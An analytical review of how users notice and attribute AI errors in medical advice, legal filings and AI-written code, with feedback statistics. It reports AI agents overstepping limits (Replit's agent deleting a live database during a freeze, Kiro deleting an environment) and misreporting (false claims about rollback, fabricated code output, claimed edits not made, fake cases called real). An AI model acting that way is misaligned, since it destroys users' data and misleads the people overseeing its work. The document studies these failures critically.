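More recent tests suggest that the problem is smaller but still exists. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in July 2026. Of the 50 that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 rated 8% as less urgent than they were, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models got 89% of cases right overall and generally recognised the emergencies. Outside emergencies, *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston,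 2026) reports a test of five chatbots in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic".

A patient who gets advice to wait has few ways of telling that it is wrong. They could look for signs of doubt, but in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high for all 23 of the emergencies they missed. They could ask again in a new chat, which catches errors that come and go. But ChatGPT Health got the asthma attack wrong in 28 of 32 responses. If each attempt were independent, two attempts would produce at least one correct answer only

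1 − (28/32)² ≈ 0.23

or 23% of the time, and the patient would then have to decide which answer to believe.

Users wouldn't notice some failures, such as the absence of a warning they had never seen. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote a case about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results.

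### Why outcomes are weak feedback

The PowerPoint novice learned within a minute that the instruction didn't work. The results of medical advice take longer to appear and are harder to trace back to the advice. The man who ate bromide felt no obvious effect on the first day, and by the time he was seriously ill he had eaten and drunk hundreds of other things.

Many illnesses also get better on their own, whatever the patient does. Suppose that a chatbot gives wrong advice about a minor infection 10% of the time, and that 95% of patients recover within a week after right advice and 90% after wrong advice. (These numbers are invented.) For a patient who recovers,

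P(advice was wrong | recovered) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.10

which is almost exactly where they started. For a patient who is still ill after a week,

P(advice was wrong | still ill) = (0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.18

and the advice was still probably right. Neither patient has learned much, but the first will probably remember that the chatbot helped. Doctors and patients meet the same ambiguity when they wonder whether a new symptom is a drug's side effect.

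Outcomes are more informative when the advice makes a big difference, as in an asthma attack. But the patient still doesn't see what would have happened with other advice. If someone waits a day on a chatbot's advice, gets worse and goes to hospital, they may conclude that their asthma was bad this time, and even feel grateful that the chatbot told them to see a doctor. If the chatbot sends them to hospital and the doctors find nothing, they can't easily tell whether the advice was sensible caution or a needless scare.

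Often no one establishes the right answer. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a four-week diary study of 25 patients in China, describes a participant with a fever that blood tests couldn't explain. A chatbot listed possible causes, and she tried to rule them out one by one. She recovered without learning the cause, so no one could say whether the list was any good. Breda and colleagues asked their participants about diagnoses at the start and two weeks later, but only 1,228 of the 13,917 (about 9%) reported one from a clinician. Some of the others presumably got better and saw no reason to see a doctor.

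### Patients who use AI to check a doctor

Doctors make mistakes too, and patients sometimes catch them with a chatbot's help. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 newspaper report that ChatGPT had identified the cause of a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had not, and note that such stories are now common. These stories don't show how often chatbots are right, because people are much less likely to tell a newspaper when a chatbot wrongly suggests a rare disease.

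Cao and colleagues describe a woman with an inflamed ear who learned the typical symptoms of a middle-ear infection from a chatbot and began to suspect that she had one. When she told her doctor, he asked whether she was sure she had heard a popping sound. She said yes, and he examined her again and confirmed the diagnosis. Another patient's doctor recommended red-light and ozone therapy. A chatbot suggested that one seven-day round was enough and that more could do damage, so she decided to stop after one, and her doctor agreed that the plan was workable.

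Neither case proves that the doctor made an error. A patient who has just read a list of symptoms may also be more likely to report them. But a model can give a useful second opinion. Breda and colleagues had clinicians read some of their participants' conversations and list possible diagnoses, and the chatbot's lists were significantly more accurate. The clinicians couldn't examine the patients or ask them questions, so this doesn't show that the chatbot would be more accurate than a doctor seeing the patient in person.

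In both Chinese cases, the patient only had to notice that the chatbot and the doctor disagreed, or might disagree, and raise it with someone who could check which was right. The same approach can catch a chatbot's mistakes, provided that the patient sees a doctor and mentions the chatbot. The man with bromism mentioned the chatbot only after his doctors had worked out what was wrong with him.

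## Invented cases in legal filings

Court decisions are an unusually good record of how people explain an AI error once someone else has caught it. Someone who cites an invented case in court often has to explain how it happened, while a patient misled by a chatbot rarely does. The judge may then include the explanation in a public decision.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known account is Judge Castel's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), from a federal court in New York. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to show that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. Schwartz had practised for about 30 years but only in state courts, and his firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT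 from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

He asked ChatGPT to argue his position, then to provide supporting cases, then to provide more, and it made the cases up. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, read the brief for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases before he signed it and filed it on 1 March 2023.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find seven of the decisions. Schwartz had searched for the full text of one, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it either, though it is unclear whether he looked before filing the brief. He later testified about his reaction to Avianca's reply: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." He said it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could have made the case up.

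Each of those guesses explains a missing case without any error by ChatGPT, and for a single case they would be reasonable. Suppose that Schwartz saw only a one in 1,000 chance that ChatGPT was inventing cases, and that a real case had a 20% chance of being missing from wherever he looked. (These numbers are invented.) After one failed search, the probability of invention is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.20) ≈ 0.005

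but after seven it is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.20⁷) ≈ 0.99

This assumes that the searches fail independently, but a subscription with few federal cases could easily lack all seven. So Avianca's brief should have worried Schwartz more than his own failed search, because Avianca's lawyers had searched separately and presumably had better access. He had also confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase, which may have reassured him about the rest.

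Judge Castel ordered the lawyers to submit copies of the decisions. In April, LoDuca signed an affidavit that Schwartz had drafted, attaching excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The excerpts had judges' names and docket numbers, but *Varghese* begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It replied that they were all real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. In May he told the court that these replies had misled him. In June he swore that he had already suspected *Varghese* was fake when he asked, and that the replies had confirmed his suspicion. Castel did not accept that Schwartz could not have imagined the cases were invented until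 the court threatened sanctions in May. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

A lawyer can be a non-expert in AI. Schwartz knew how to check whether a case exists and knew of free websites for it. He may not have known that chatbots invent cases. Had he known, he would have understood what an empty search result meant. He was also new to this area of federal law, so he may not have recognized bad legal reasoning.

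### People without lawyers

Felicity Harber had no lawyer in *Harber v HMRC*, a UK tax tribunal case from 2023. HMRC, the tax authority, had penalised her for not telling it that she owed tax on a property sale. She argued that her mental health and her ignorance of the law gave her a reasonable excuse, and supplied summaries of nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers had won on such grounds. Neither HMRC's representative nor the tribunal could find any of the decisions.

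Harber said that a friend in a solicitor's office had provided the cases. When the tribunal asked whether AI had been involved, she said it was possible. But she couldn't see what difference it made, since there must be other cases that made the same point. She then asked how the tribunal could be sure HMRC's cases were genuine. The tribunal replied that HMRC had supplied the full judgments and that they were also on public websites, which Harber hadn't known about. The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known her cases were invented or how to check them, but she lost the appeal.

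Her question was fair, because she had no way of telling a real case from a fake one. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) draw on US court decisions and point out that people who represent themselves usually lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can fabricate cases.

Other people without lawyers have explained themselves differently. In *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone*, a Colorado appeal decided in December 2024, a tenant admitted he had used AI to help prepare his brief and hadn't checked the result. In *Specter Aviation v. Laprade*, a Quebec case from October 2025, Jean Laprade apologised for any imperfections in his defence but said he couldn't have defended himself without AI, which may well have been true. The judge fined him 5,000 Canadian dollars. Laprade was justifying his use of the tool rather than explaining the error,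 much like the graduate students who kept using chatbots because it saved time.

### What people tell judges

In most of these explanations, the filer claims not to have understood the tool, blames a helper or insists that the legal point stands anyway. Harber gave the last two explanations within minutes of each other.

The excuse of not understanding the tool was more believable from Schwartz in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, than it would be from a lawyer today. It is still plausible from a tenant who has never been to court. The excuse is also close to self-blame, because the person admits that they should have known better or checked.

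People who blame a helper may or may not be telling the truth. If Harber's friend did use a chatbot, Harber may never have seen it, and so may have had no reason to watch for invented cases. But according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, a Colorado lawyer in *People v. Crabill* (2023) found the problem before a hearing, didn't tell the court, and later falsely blamed a legal intern.

Claiming that a legal point stands even though the case cited for it was invented treats the citation as inessential. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal, *LeTennier*, in which the bank's lawyers found that the borrower's lawyer had cited six nonexistent cases, and the borrower's side then cited more in reply. At the hearing, the borrower's lawyer estimated that "like 90%" of the citations were accurate and said that some weren't really germane. Above the Law, a legal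 news site, reports that the court counted at least 23 fabricated authorities across five filings. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a 2025 Oregon case, the judge called it a coverup when fake cases were removed from a filing but the statements of law they had supported stayed in.

Someone who believed a legal point because ChatGPT supplied a case for it should believe it less once the case turns out to be fake, although the point may still be right. Schwartz's first prompt asked ChatGPT to argue for a conclusion, and ChatGPT asserted that conclusion before offering any cases, so deleting the citations would have left him with only ChatGPT's unsupported assertion.

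All of these explanations come from people who were trying to avoid a penalty or save a case, so they are poor evidence of what anyone believed when they filed. *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) reviewed 23 cases of sanctioned lawyers. Judges in many of them noted that the simplest way to get a lighter penalty was to admit the AI use immediately and act humble. So even a lawyer who privately blames ChatGPT has good reason to tell the judge that it was all their own fault, and anyone who had doubts before filing has good reason to say they had none.

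Dated chat logs would be better evidence. Schwartz's screenshots didn't show when he asked about *Varghese*, so it was unclear whether he had asked before filing the brief, before sending the copies, or only once he was in trouble.

### How many cases, and whose

*AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material, mostly fake citations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, started it in 2025 after noticing how little data there was. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A separate UK list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October.

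Most of the cases worldwide involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Vaquill counted 1,492 US entries on 12 October 2026, of which 885 (59%) involved self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports a similar split for June.

This doesn't mean self-represented people are worse than lawyers at catching errors, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group files. If self-represented people filed 80% of them, for example, lawyers would appear in the database more than twice as often per document.

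### Who finds the invented cases

In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers questioned the citations, the judge ran a separate search, and the clerk of the court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that it hadn't. This seems typical. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analysed 114 US cases involving lawyers in which the other side, the court or both had identified the fakes.

Opposing lawyers have a motive to look for invented cases, since exposing one discredits the argument that rests on it. They may also get paid. A court in Illinois ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that had discovered their fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. A chatbot user at home has no opponent checking the chatbot's answers, and nobody is paid for finding errors such as a menu option that doesn't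 exist.

Legal citations are also unusually easy to check. ChatGPT's reference for *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339, points to page 1339 in volume 925 of a published series of federal decisions, but that page contains part of a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*. Very few chatbot answers tell readers exactly where to look to find out that something was invented.

Even so, opponents and judges miss some invented cases. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal from 2025, the opposing lawyers learned about the fabricated citations only when the court demanded an explanation (UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*). The ABA Journal reports that other US courts have faulted lawyers for not catching fake citations in the other side's filings.

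Invented cases can also end up in a judge's own ruling, as *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025) describes. Nimat Shahid asked a Georgia trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had improperly notified her by publishing a notice instead of delivering the papers. The court refused, in an order that relied on cases that didn't exist. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appears to have drafted the order. Shahid pointed out the fake cases on appeal, and the appeals court threw out the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and penalised Lynch.

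If Shahid had not appealed, the order would have stood and nobody would have counted it as an AI error. Charlotin lists another case, the California appeal *H. C. v. Contreras* from May 2026, under both "lawyer" and "judge" for fabricated case law. The higher court reversed that decision too.

### Errors that nobody caught

The database includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, apart from a few decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Charlotin says the full set of fake citations is "necessarily wider", and it could be much wider. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases (KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026)). Most of those lawsuits may contain no invented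 cases, but the database can't be used to check.

This is the same selection effect as in the AI Incident Database, which also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes it as a formula for any institution that reviews documents. If *V* is the number of documents, *p* the probability that one contains an error and *d* the probability that a reviewer detects it, then

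errors caught = *V* × *p* × *d*

errors missed = *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 filings with a 5% error rate contain 500 errors, and courts that detect 40% of them catch 200 and miss 300. If the number of filings doubles and overstretched reviewers detect only 20% of the errors, courts miss 800 but still catch 200, so the database would show no change.

The same problem makes the latest trend hard to interpret. Robert reports that cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200, though recent decisions may take a while to reach the database. Charlotin mostly attributes the decline to better models, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

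Better models could plausibly explain the fall in 2026, but progress has not been steady. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented or attached to the wrong case. This rate fell to 1.2% for the best GPT-4o model in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so newer models could still explain the fall.

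The 19% fall from 462 to 376 could mean 19% fewer errors, or the same number of errors and a 19% lower chance of catching each one. Errors may be getting harder to catch. An opponent can expose an invented case with one search, but has to read a real one to find that it doesn't support the argument. If models now invent fewer cases and misdescribe more real ones, the count will fall faster than the number of errors. The count also depends on the stamina of one researcher, who told Bloomberg that keeping up the database was starting to feel like "a bit too much".

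Even when a court catches an error, the AI tool's developer may learn little from it. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name the tool. A developer reading the other 470 could not tell whether its own system had invented the cases.

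## Defects in AI-written code

Code is a favourable test of whether users can oversee AI, because programmers can run AI-written code within seconds and bad code often crashes. Someone who gets medical advice from a chatbot may wait months to learn whether it was right. If programmers still miss many errors, AI developers should expect users who get slower feedback to miss even more.

### An experiment with silent defects

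In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do six short Python tasks with a coding agent. All knew basic Python, and six rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. In each task the agent wrote one function, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They also had to run an automatic check, which the researchers had told them covered only basic functionality.

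The researchers controlled what the agent wrote. Each participant got two correct functions, two that visibly failed the check, and two with a silent defect that the check didn't catch. One participant's last task had no usable result, which left 71 tasks with a silent defect.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 16.7% of theirs, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginners' figure was based on only about two successes in 12 tasks, but the trend across all 36 participants was statistically significant. Participants who often delegate work to AI agents weren't measurably better at catching the agent's mistakes. The success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of defects could easily have produced a different average.

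In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Half of the functions that initially passed the check were defective by design, though such confidence could be reasonable for someone used to an agent whose code nearly always works. Confidence was also nearly as high for missed defects as for fixed ones (4.12 against 4.30 in the first half of the experiment), so these users' ratings would not have helped anyone find the defective code.

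Participants were better at judging their own effort. Of the sixteen who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they fixed the defect, and one said the opposite.

### Where the checking broke down

Most participants did check the code. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did something beyond the required check, but often it couldn't have revealed the defect. The 43 unfixed defects break down like this:

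| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent wrote a function to add up a member's charges, but the function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Given a $50 charge and a $50 refund, it should return zero, but it returns 50. Testing it with a cancelled charge does not reveal this defect, even though cancelled charges are sensible to check.

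In five tasks, participants had the evidence on the screen but didn't see what it meant. This can easily happen when someone runs a test without first working out the right answer. For example, an incorrect balance of 50 can seem right because it is a plausible amount and the function didn't crash.

The four defects that participants recognised but couldn't fix still count as successes for oversight, because a user can report a bug without knowing how to fix it. Adding them to the 28 means participants noticed 32 of the 71 silent defects, or about 45%.

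Some participants left the checking to the agent. One pasted in the instructions and asked it to handle unusual cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. This can work, but an agent that misinterprets the refund rule may repeat the mistake in its tests.

### After a visible failure

Participants did the tasks in two rounds of three, and saw their results after the first. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. In the second round, they recognised the defect more often when they checked, but they didn't check more often. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, suspected a trap and checked more carefully from then on. Ordinary users don't get a list of the errors they missed, so the first round is probably the better guide to how they behave.

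When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%), but when one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure puts people on their guard and that the effect may fade quickly.

The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the result doesn't fit this explanation very well. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects they met before the visible failure in the same round. If the warning had simply worn off, the rate should have gone back to around 39%, not dropped to 9%. Perhaps seeing the agent succeed after a failure makes people more complacent than they were to begin with. Chance seems at least as likely, although the difference survived an adjustment for how hard the tasks were. Overall, participants did about equally well before a visible failure (39%) and after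 one (40%). (The 12 and the 1 make 13 of 35, whereas 40% would be 14, so one of the paper's counts seems to be slightly off.)

### People who don't read the code

Everyone in the experiment could read Python, but some people build software by describing what they want to an AI and barely looking at the code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named this "vibe coding". *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which vibe coders reviewed AI-written code minimally or trusted it uncritically.

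Dissanayake and colleagues heard similar accounts when they interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI before their experiment. One student asks an agent to build something, tries a few functions and carries on without reading the code. Another doesn't look at much of what the agent is doing "unless it is not working". A third knew this was a bad habit and called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common the habit is, and some interviewees had decided that a task wasn't worth checking.

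Someone who judges software only by using it gets quick feedback on the cases they happen to try. Suppose that the billing function goes into a real app and that 2% of charges are later refunded. If the builder tries ten typical charges, the chance that at least one involves a refund is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

so the app will probably look fine. After 100 charges the chance is about 87%, but by then the first person in a position to notice may be a customer with a wrong bill, who doesn't know that an AI wrote the code.

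People can become more confident in software just from seeing it produce an answer. O'Brien and colleagues describe research from before language models that found this with spreadsheets, even though people had no sign of whether the values were right. The same research found that people were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one.

### Mistaken beliefs about programming assistants

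Code gives quick feedback only if someone runs it, and users can be wrong about whether the assistant has run it. O'Brien and colleagues studied conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a free chatbot, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that could not open web pages or run code. They used language models to screen 11,429 conversations involving Python, then read 754 of them and found 450 in which the user seemed to assume an ability the chatbot lacked.

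These were the most common requests, with the share of conversations in which the chatbot ever stated plainly that it couldn't do something:

| What the user wanted the chatbot to do | Conversations | With a plain refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Read a web page or other online source | 221 | 25.3% |
| Calculate an answer | 85 | 25.9% |
| Run code | 84 | 35.7% |
| Produce an image, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% |

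The chatbot sometimes pretended to do what a user asked instead of refusing. When one user asked to see the result of some code, it made up plausible output and described it as the result of running the code. A user who believed this would think the code had passed a test when nobody had run it.

In another conversation, a user asked for a program to analyse a weather dataset and gave its web address. The chatbot couldn't open it, so it guessed that the data had columns called Month, Day and Hour. The program crashed. When the user pasted in the error message, the chatbot answered that the columns didn't seem to exist and told the user to make sure the dataset had loaded correctly. The user had noticed the failure immediately, which is the advantage of code, but the chatbot's explanation pointed to the user's data instead of its own guess.

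Visible failures may correct these beliefs better than hidden ones. Of the internet addresses from which someone asked the chatbot to read an online source, 18% had such requests in more than one conversation. None had repeat requests involving images, where the failure was usually obvious. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who hit an obvious failure may have stopped using the chatbot.

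The study can't show what users believed, because some may have been testing the chatbot. It is also dated, since many current assistants can search the web and run code, and asking them to do so is often reasonable. Users now have to work out whether the assistant actually did it in a given case.

### Separating bad prompts from bad answers

In *Should I Give Up Now?*, Tie, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to establish who was at fault when ChatGPT didn't help. They watched 21 students and five professional developers rebuild a web page with GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and later repeated the study with six professionals using GPT-5.1. They counted any response that didn't fully help as a failure, including needlessly complicated answers as well as wrong ones.

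The researchers held the user responsible if, for example, the prompt left out something ChatGPT needed. They held ChatGPT responsible if the prompt was clear enough but the answer didn't meet its requirements. A failure could have several causes. The researchers' counts add up to 54 causes from users and 99 from ChatGPT in the sessions with the older models, and 16 and 29 in those with GPT-5.1. Users contributed about 35% of the causes in both cases, so anyone who always blamed their prompt, or always blamed ChatGPT, would often have been wrong.

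To separate the causes, the researchers compared the results when different participants gave ChatGPT similar prompts, which a user working alone can't do. One professional with more than five years' experience kept changing a prompt without getting a different answer, and said, "I don't know if it's a problem with my prompts or with ChatGPT." Programming skill helps people find a defect, but they may still not know whether a better prompt would have avoided it.

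Another participant made the opposite mistake to the PowerPoint novices, blaming ChatGPT for a page they had broken themselves. They had renamed a file without realising that ChatGPT's code depended on its name. O'Brien and colleagues also mention a study in which non-experts attributed failures to the model's limits rather than to their prompts. So some complaints that reach a developer will be about users' own mistakes.

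One of the professionals using GPT-5.1 tried to run ChatGPT's code in its preview window to check whether a bug was already there or they had introduced it themselves. This was a good test, but the preview worked only some of the time. GPT-5.1 also sometimes reported making a change when the code was exactly the same.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, which lets people create software by describing it. After nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr says this happened during a freeze on changes, which the team had demanded in eleven warnings in capital letters.

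Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to running commands without permission and "panicking" when database queries came back empty. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the app back to an earlier version. He tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Replit had already stated in its quick-start guide that a rollback undoes database changes.

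Anyone could see that the data was gone, but the false claim about recovery was closer to a silent error. If Lemkin had accepted it, he might have lost the data for good and blamed the loss only on the deletion. He told Fortune that, with what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent. The agent's later claim that it had panicked should also be doubted, and is weak evidence of why it deleted the data.

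SaaStr mostly blamed Replit, but it also wrote "Our fault?" about never having imagined that the version its team was experimenting with and the live app would share a database. A professional developer might have thought to ask. But Replit had designed it that way, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted the blame, writing that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). Replit then separated test databases from live ones, improved its rollbacks, gave the agent access to the company's documentation, and began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

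### Amazon and "user error"

Amazon explained a similar failure differently. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), went down after engineers let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make some changes. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

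Amazon responded that the cause was "user error", not AI. It said someone had given a role the wrong permissions, which could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. Amazon also said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions. According to The Decoder, an AWS spokesperson added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

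There is a good case for Amazon's view. Engineers can't foresee every mistake that a tool or a colleague might make, but they can limit what either is able to destroy. With the right permissions, Kiro's decision would have done no harm. Yet the permissions alone didn't delete anything either. The risk depends on both:

P(damage) = P(too much access) × P(destructive action, given too much access)

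Amazon's explanation concerns the first factor, while the Financial Times's sources pointed to the second. An error that could happen with any tool may still be more likely with some tools than with others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer with too much access wrongly deletes something once in 10,000 changes, and an agent once in 1,000. The same misconfigured role would then be ten times as dangerous when the agent uses it, and "user error" would describe only part of the problem. Amazon's statement gives no error rates for engineers or agents.

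In March 2026 Amazon had to explain itself again, this time over a series of outages on its shopping website. It said that only one involved AI, and that in this case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But it called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed the engineering team's error and the systems that let it spread too far. That description is odd, because following wrong advice from an AI tool is overreliance, even if a person reading the old wiki might have reached the same wrong conclusion and better systems would have contained the damage.

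| | Replit | Kiro | Amazon's shopping site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brought it to public attention | The user, on social media | Unnamed sources, through the Financial Times | Press reports on internal documents |
| What the company blamed | Its own product | A user's access settings | A user error, and systems that let it spread |
| What the company says it changed | Separate databases, better rollbacks, documentation for the agent | Safeguards including peer review for access to live systems | Internal guidance |

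Replit and Amazon assigned blame differently, but both restricted access to live systems. Replit also changed what its agent knew, while the only safeguard named in Amazon's statement on Kiro concerns people's access. If Kiro deletes things too readily, peer review may protect Amazon without protecting customers who use Kiro elsewhere.

The companies also had different reasons for their explanations. Lemkin was a customer with an audience, so blaming him would have looked bad. At Amazon the "user" was one of its own engineers, and GeekWire notes that Amazon sells agentic tools to AWS customers, which makes stories about AI-caused outages especially unwelcome. Both explanations may still have been sincere.

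Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the Kiro disruption, and offers this as evidence that the impact was small. That may be right, but some customers may have found Cost Explorer unavailable, assumed it was a glitch and tried again the next day.

A company's choice of explanation can also affect its own records. Before the March meeting about the shopping site, an internal Amazon document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that someone later deleted the reference to AI, according to Fortune (2026). The deletion may have corrected a mistake, since Amazon maintains that only one incident involved AI. But a count of AI errors based on the causes Amazon gave would miss even that incident.

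## How complaints and ratings reach developers

A user who has noticed an error and blamed it on the AI system can respond in several ways, and most of them tell the developer very little:

| What the user does | What the developer could learn | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the request | The first answer probably didn't help | Whether the answer was wrong or the request was vague |
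| Corrects the chatbot | What the user thinks is wrong, and sometimes the right answer | Whether the user is right |
| Leaves | When the conversation ended | Whether the user was satisfied, busy or fed up |
| Presses thumbs-down | Which answer the user disliked | Why |
| Posts about it publicly | What the answer looked like, and whether other people recognise the problem | How often it happens, and what the user typed earlier |
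| Files an incident report | What harm followed | What went wrong inside the system |

The first three are recorded only in the chat log, so the developer learns of them only if a person or program reviews it.

### Arguing with the chatbot

In a master's thesis at Radboud University, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) studied how people object to factual errors inside a chat. Erdal searched WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, for users who kept objecting over several messages. The search found 24 such conversations, and Erdal analysed six closely. Because the search relied on words like "wrong" and on repeated apologies from the chatbot, it doesn't show how common these objections are.

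Users contradicted the chatbot, quizzed it on things they already knew, asked it to confirm their own theory of what had gone wrong, or complained. One user wanted a paragraph on *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, a Canadian case about a patient's right to refuse treatment. ChatGPT wrote that it concerned a woman sterilised without her consent. The user typed the case name again, got the same story and left. Half a minute later they made the same request in a new chat, and ChatGPT wrote that the case was about a girl whose parents had refused blood transfusions. This time the user objected, got more wrong versions, and then pasted in 175 words of correct information.

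A developer who saw only the first chat would see a repeated case name and then the user leaving. In the second chat, the same person supplied the error, the correction and the evidence for it within minutes.

Other users gave the developer less information. One told ChatGPT that it had the wrong name for a hymn but deliberately withheld the right one. Another had compared ChatGPT's claims about ancient Greek texts with the website it cited, and asked for the full text of a passage as a final test. ChatGPT failed, and the user, who had some of the best evidence of an error, left without mentioning it.

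When a user complains to a chatbot about an error, which may feel like reporting it, often the only reply comes from the chatbot itself, and that reply can contain a new excuse. After giving a frustrated user three dead links to a laptop support page, ChatGPT said the link might have changed "since I last checked", though it had never checked. Another user corrected the catalogue number of an asteroid and asked whether ChatGPT had hallucinated. ChatGPT answered that this was "not a hallucination but rather an error in the information provided". The user's explanation was right, and the user didn't give in.

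### How often users give feedback

Users rarely rate AI output. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 professional developers at Google who used an in-house coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns. A language model detected positive or negative wording in their messages about 13 times as often as they gave ratings, and its labels matched human judgement in 75% of a sample. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), people who used an AI tool to review research papers voted on 690 of its 27,587 comments.

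Users also give feedback in their messages. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 conversations with various chatbots and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. Users repeated or reworded a request 37 times, told the chatbot it was wrong 31 times, asked for clarification 24 times, and praised the chatbot nine times.

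| Signal | How often it appeared |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down (Nam and colleagues) | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Positive or negative wording (Nam and colleagues) | about 8% of turns |
| Votes on an AI reviewer's comments (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*) | 2.5% of comments |
| Feedback in the user's own words (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | 35% of conversations |

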